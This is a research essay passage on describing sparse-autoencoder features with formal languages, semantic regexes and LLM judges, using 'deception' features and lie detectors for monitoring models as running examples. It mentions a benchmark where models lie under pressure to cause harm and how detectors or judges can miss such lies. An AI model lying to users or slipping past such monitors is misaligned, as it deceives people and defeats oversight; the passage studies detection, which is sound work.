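One can reasonably doubt that formal classes matter for features like these, because deception is a matter of meaning, and no finite list of words or grammar of brackets defines it. *Membership Testing for Semantic Regular Expressions* (Huang, Amini and colleagues, 2024) calls ordinary regular expressions a bad tool for semantic categories and recommends asking a language model or a database instead. On this view, "deceptive" can be classified as regular or context-free only after someone has fixed the exact set of deceptive texts, which nobody will do.

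English can express nesting, counting and exceptions, which semantic regexes have no elements for. Yet in tests by Boggust and colleagues, English scored only slightly higher on detection and about the same on clarity. These small gaps are some evidence that the extra expressive power is not essential, although English did have a clear lead on purity.

Rough labels have also been enough for practical work. Anthropic found, without needing an exact definition of "fake or suspicious content", that suppressing the feature with that label changes what a model does.

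The SAE's dictionary may cause more errors than the description language does. No description of features can recover the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that a good score shows only that the description fits the feature, which may not be a genuine part of the model's computation. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) calls a feature "fake" if it often fires on random token sequences. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE can work well without learning features that another training run would reproduce.

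Some exceptions in descriptions may come from the SAE's dictionary. Friedman and colleagues compare the web-address feature that turns off after "twitter" to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features. A better dictionary might have a single feature for web addresses, whose description would need no exception.

Researchers can also detect deception without features from a dictionary. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared detectors trained on the activations of Gemma-2-27B with ones trained on its SAE features. The detectors trained on SAE features generally did as well or slightly worse, except in one setting where models lie under pressure to cause harm. A detector trained on examples of lies doesn't need a written description.

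### Where the difficulty goes

The near-tie between English and semantic regexes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests rarely included texts where nesting or counting matters. Dictionary errors add to description errors rather than replacing them. A better dictionary could remove an exception that the SAE created, but not a comparison of counts that the network makes by averaging. A trained detector is also a feature with its own feature language. Without a description, nobody has stated what the detector responds to, and it may have learned a keyword.

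Abstract features can also have a structural part. "The assistant is lying to the user", "a character in the assistant's story is lying" and "the user asks whether the assistant lied" all concern deception, and a feature labeled "deception" might detect any of them. They differ in who is speaking and at what level of quotation. A grammar can keep track of the speaker even though it can't define lying, so formal language classes apply to the structural part of the feature, which may matter most for monitoring a model.

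A notation can include semantic categories by leaving them to a judge. Huang, Amini and colleagues define this exactly. They add one operation to regular expressions: $r \wedge \langle q \rangle$ matches the strings that match $r$ and for which an external judge answers "yes" to the question $q$. Let $O_q$ be the set of all strings that get a "yes". Then

$$[\![\, r \wedge \langle q \rangle \,]\!] = [\![\, r \,]\!] \cap O_q ,$$

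where $[\![\,r\,]\!]$ is the set of strings that $r$ matches. If every $O_q$ is regular, every expression in this notation describes a regular language, because regular languages are closed under "and". If the judge can answer any question, the single expression $\Sigma^* \wedge \langle q \rangle$ can describe any set of texts at all. The notation's class therefore depends entirely on the judge. The same is true of the fields and contexts in semantic regexes, and of English descriptions that a language model applies to texts.

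The judge is usually a transformer, so if it answers in a single pass, it has the same kind of limits as the network under study. The pretrained models that Altabaa and colleagues tested without reasoning failed to compute the majority of 128 bits, so a judge may well misapply a correct description that involves counting or nesting. A judge that reasons step by step can do more, but it needs more compute and can still make mistakes.

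Suppose that in the invented example both the feature and the judge follow the one-level rule, and the description is "the instruction is inside quoted text". The judge then matches the feature on all 1,000 texts, so the description scores 100% even though it is wrong about 30 of them. Feldhus and Kopf also warn that a high score may reflect the judge's skill at matching patterns instead of the quality of the description.

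The answers also have to stay the same between uses. Huang, Amini and colleagues set the language model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, and store each answer to reuse when the question is repeated. That fixes the set $O_q$ for one judge, but another judge may produce a different set from the same words. Vague English makes this more likely. More than 30% of the neuron descriptions that OpenAI generated contain the phrase "related to", and Huang, Geiger and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. They suggest that an existing formal notation, such as a programming language, may be a better medium.

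Boggust and colleagues propose designing similar structured languages for safety guardrails, where such ambiguities would have practical consequences. One way to limit them is to give the judge only questions of meaning. In an example from Huang, Amini and colleagues, a program searches source code for passwords left there by mistake. An ordinary regular expression finds each piece of quoted text, and the language model only checks whether it looks like a password. For quoted instructions, a counter could track the open quotations while the judge checks whether a sentence is an instruction. Researchers could then test the counter on quotations nested to any depth, and measure the judge's errors on single sentences, where nesting doesn't matter.
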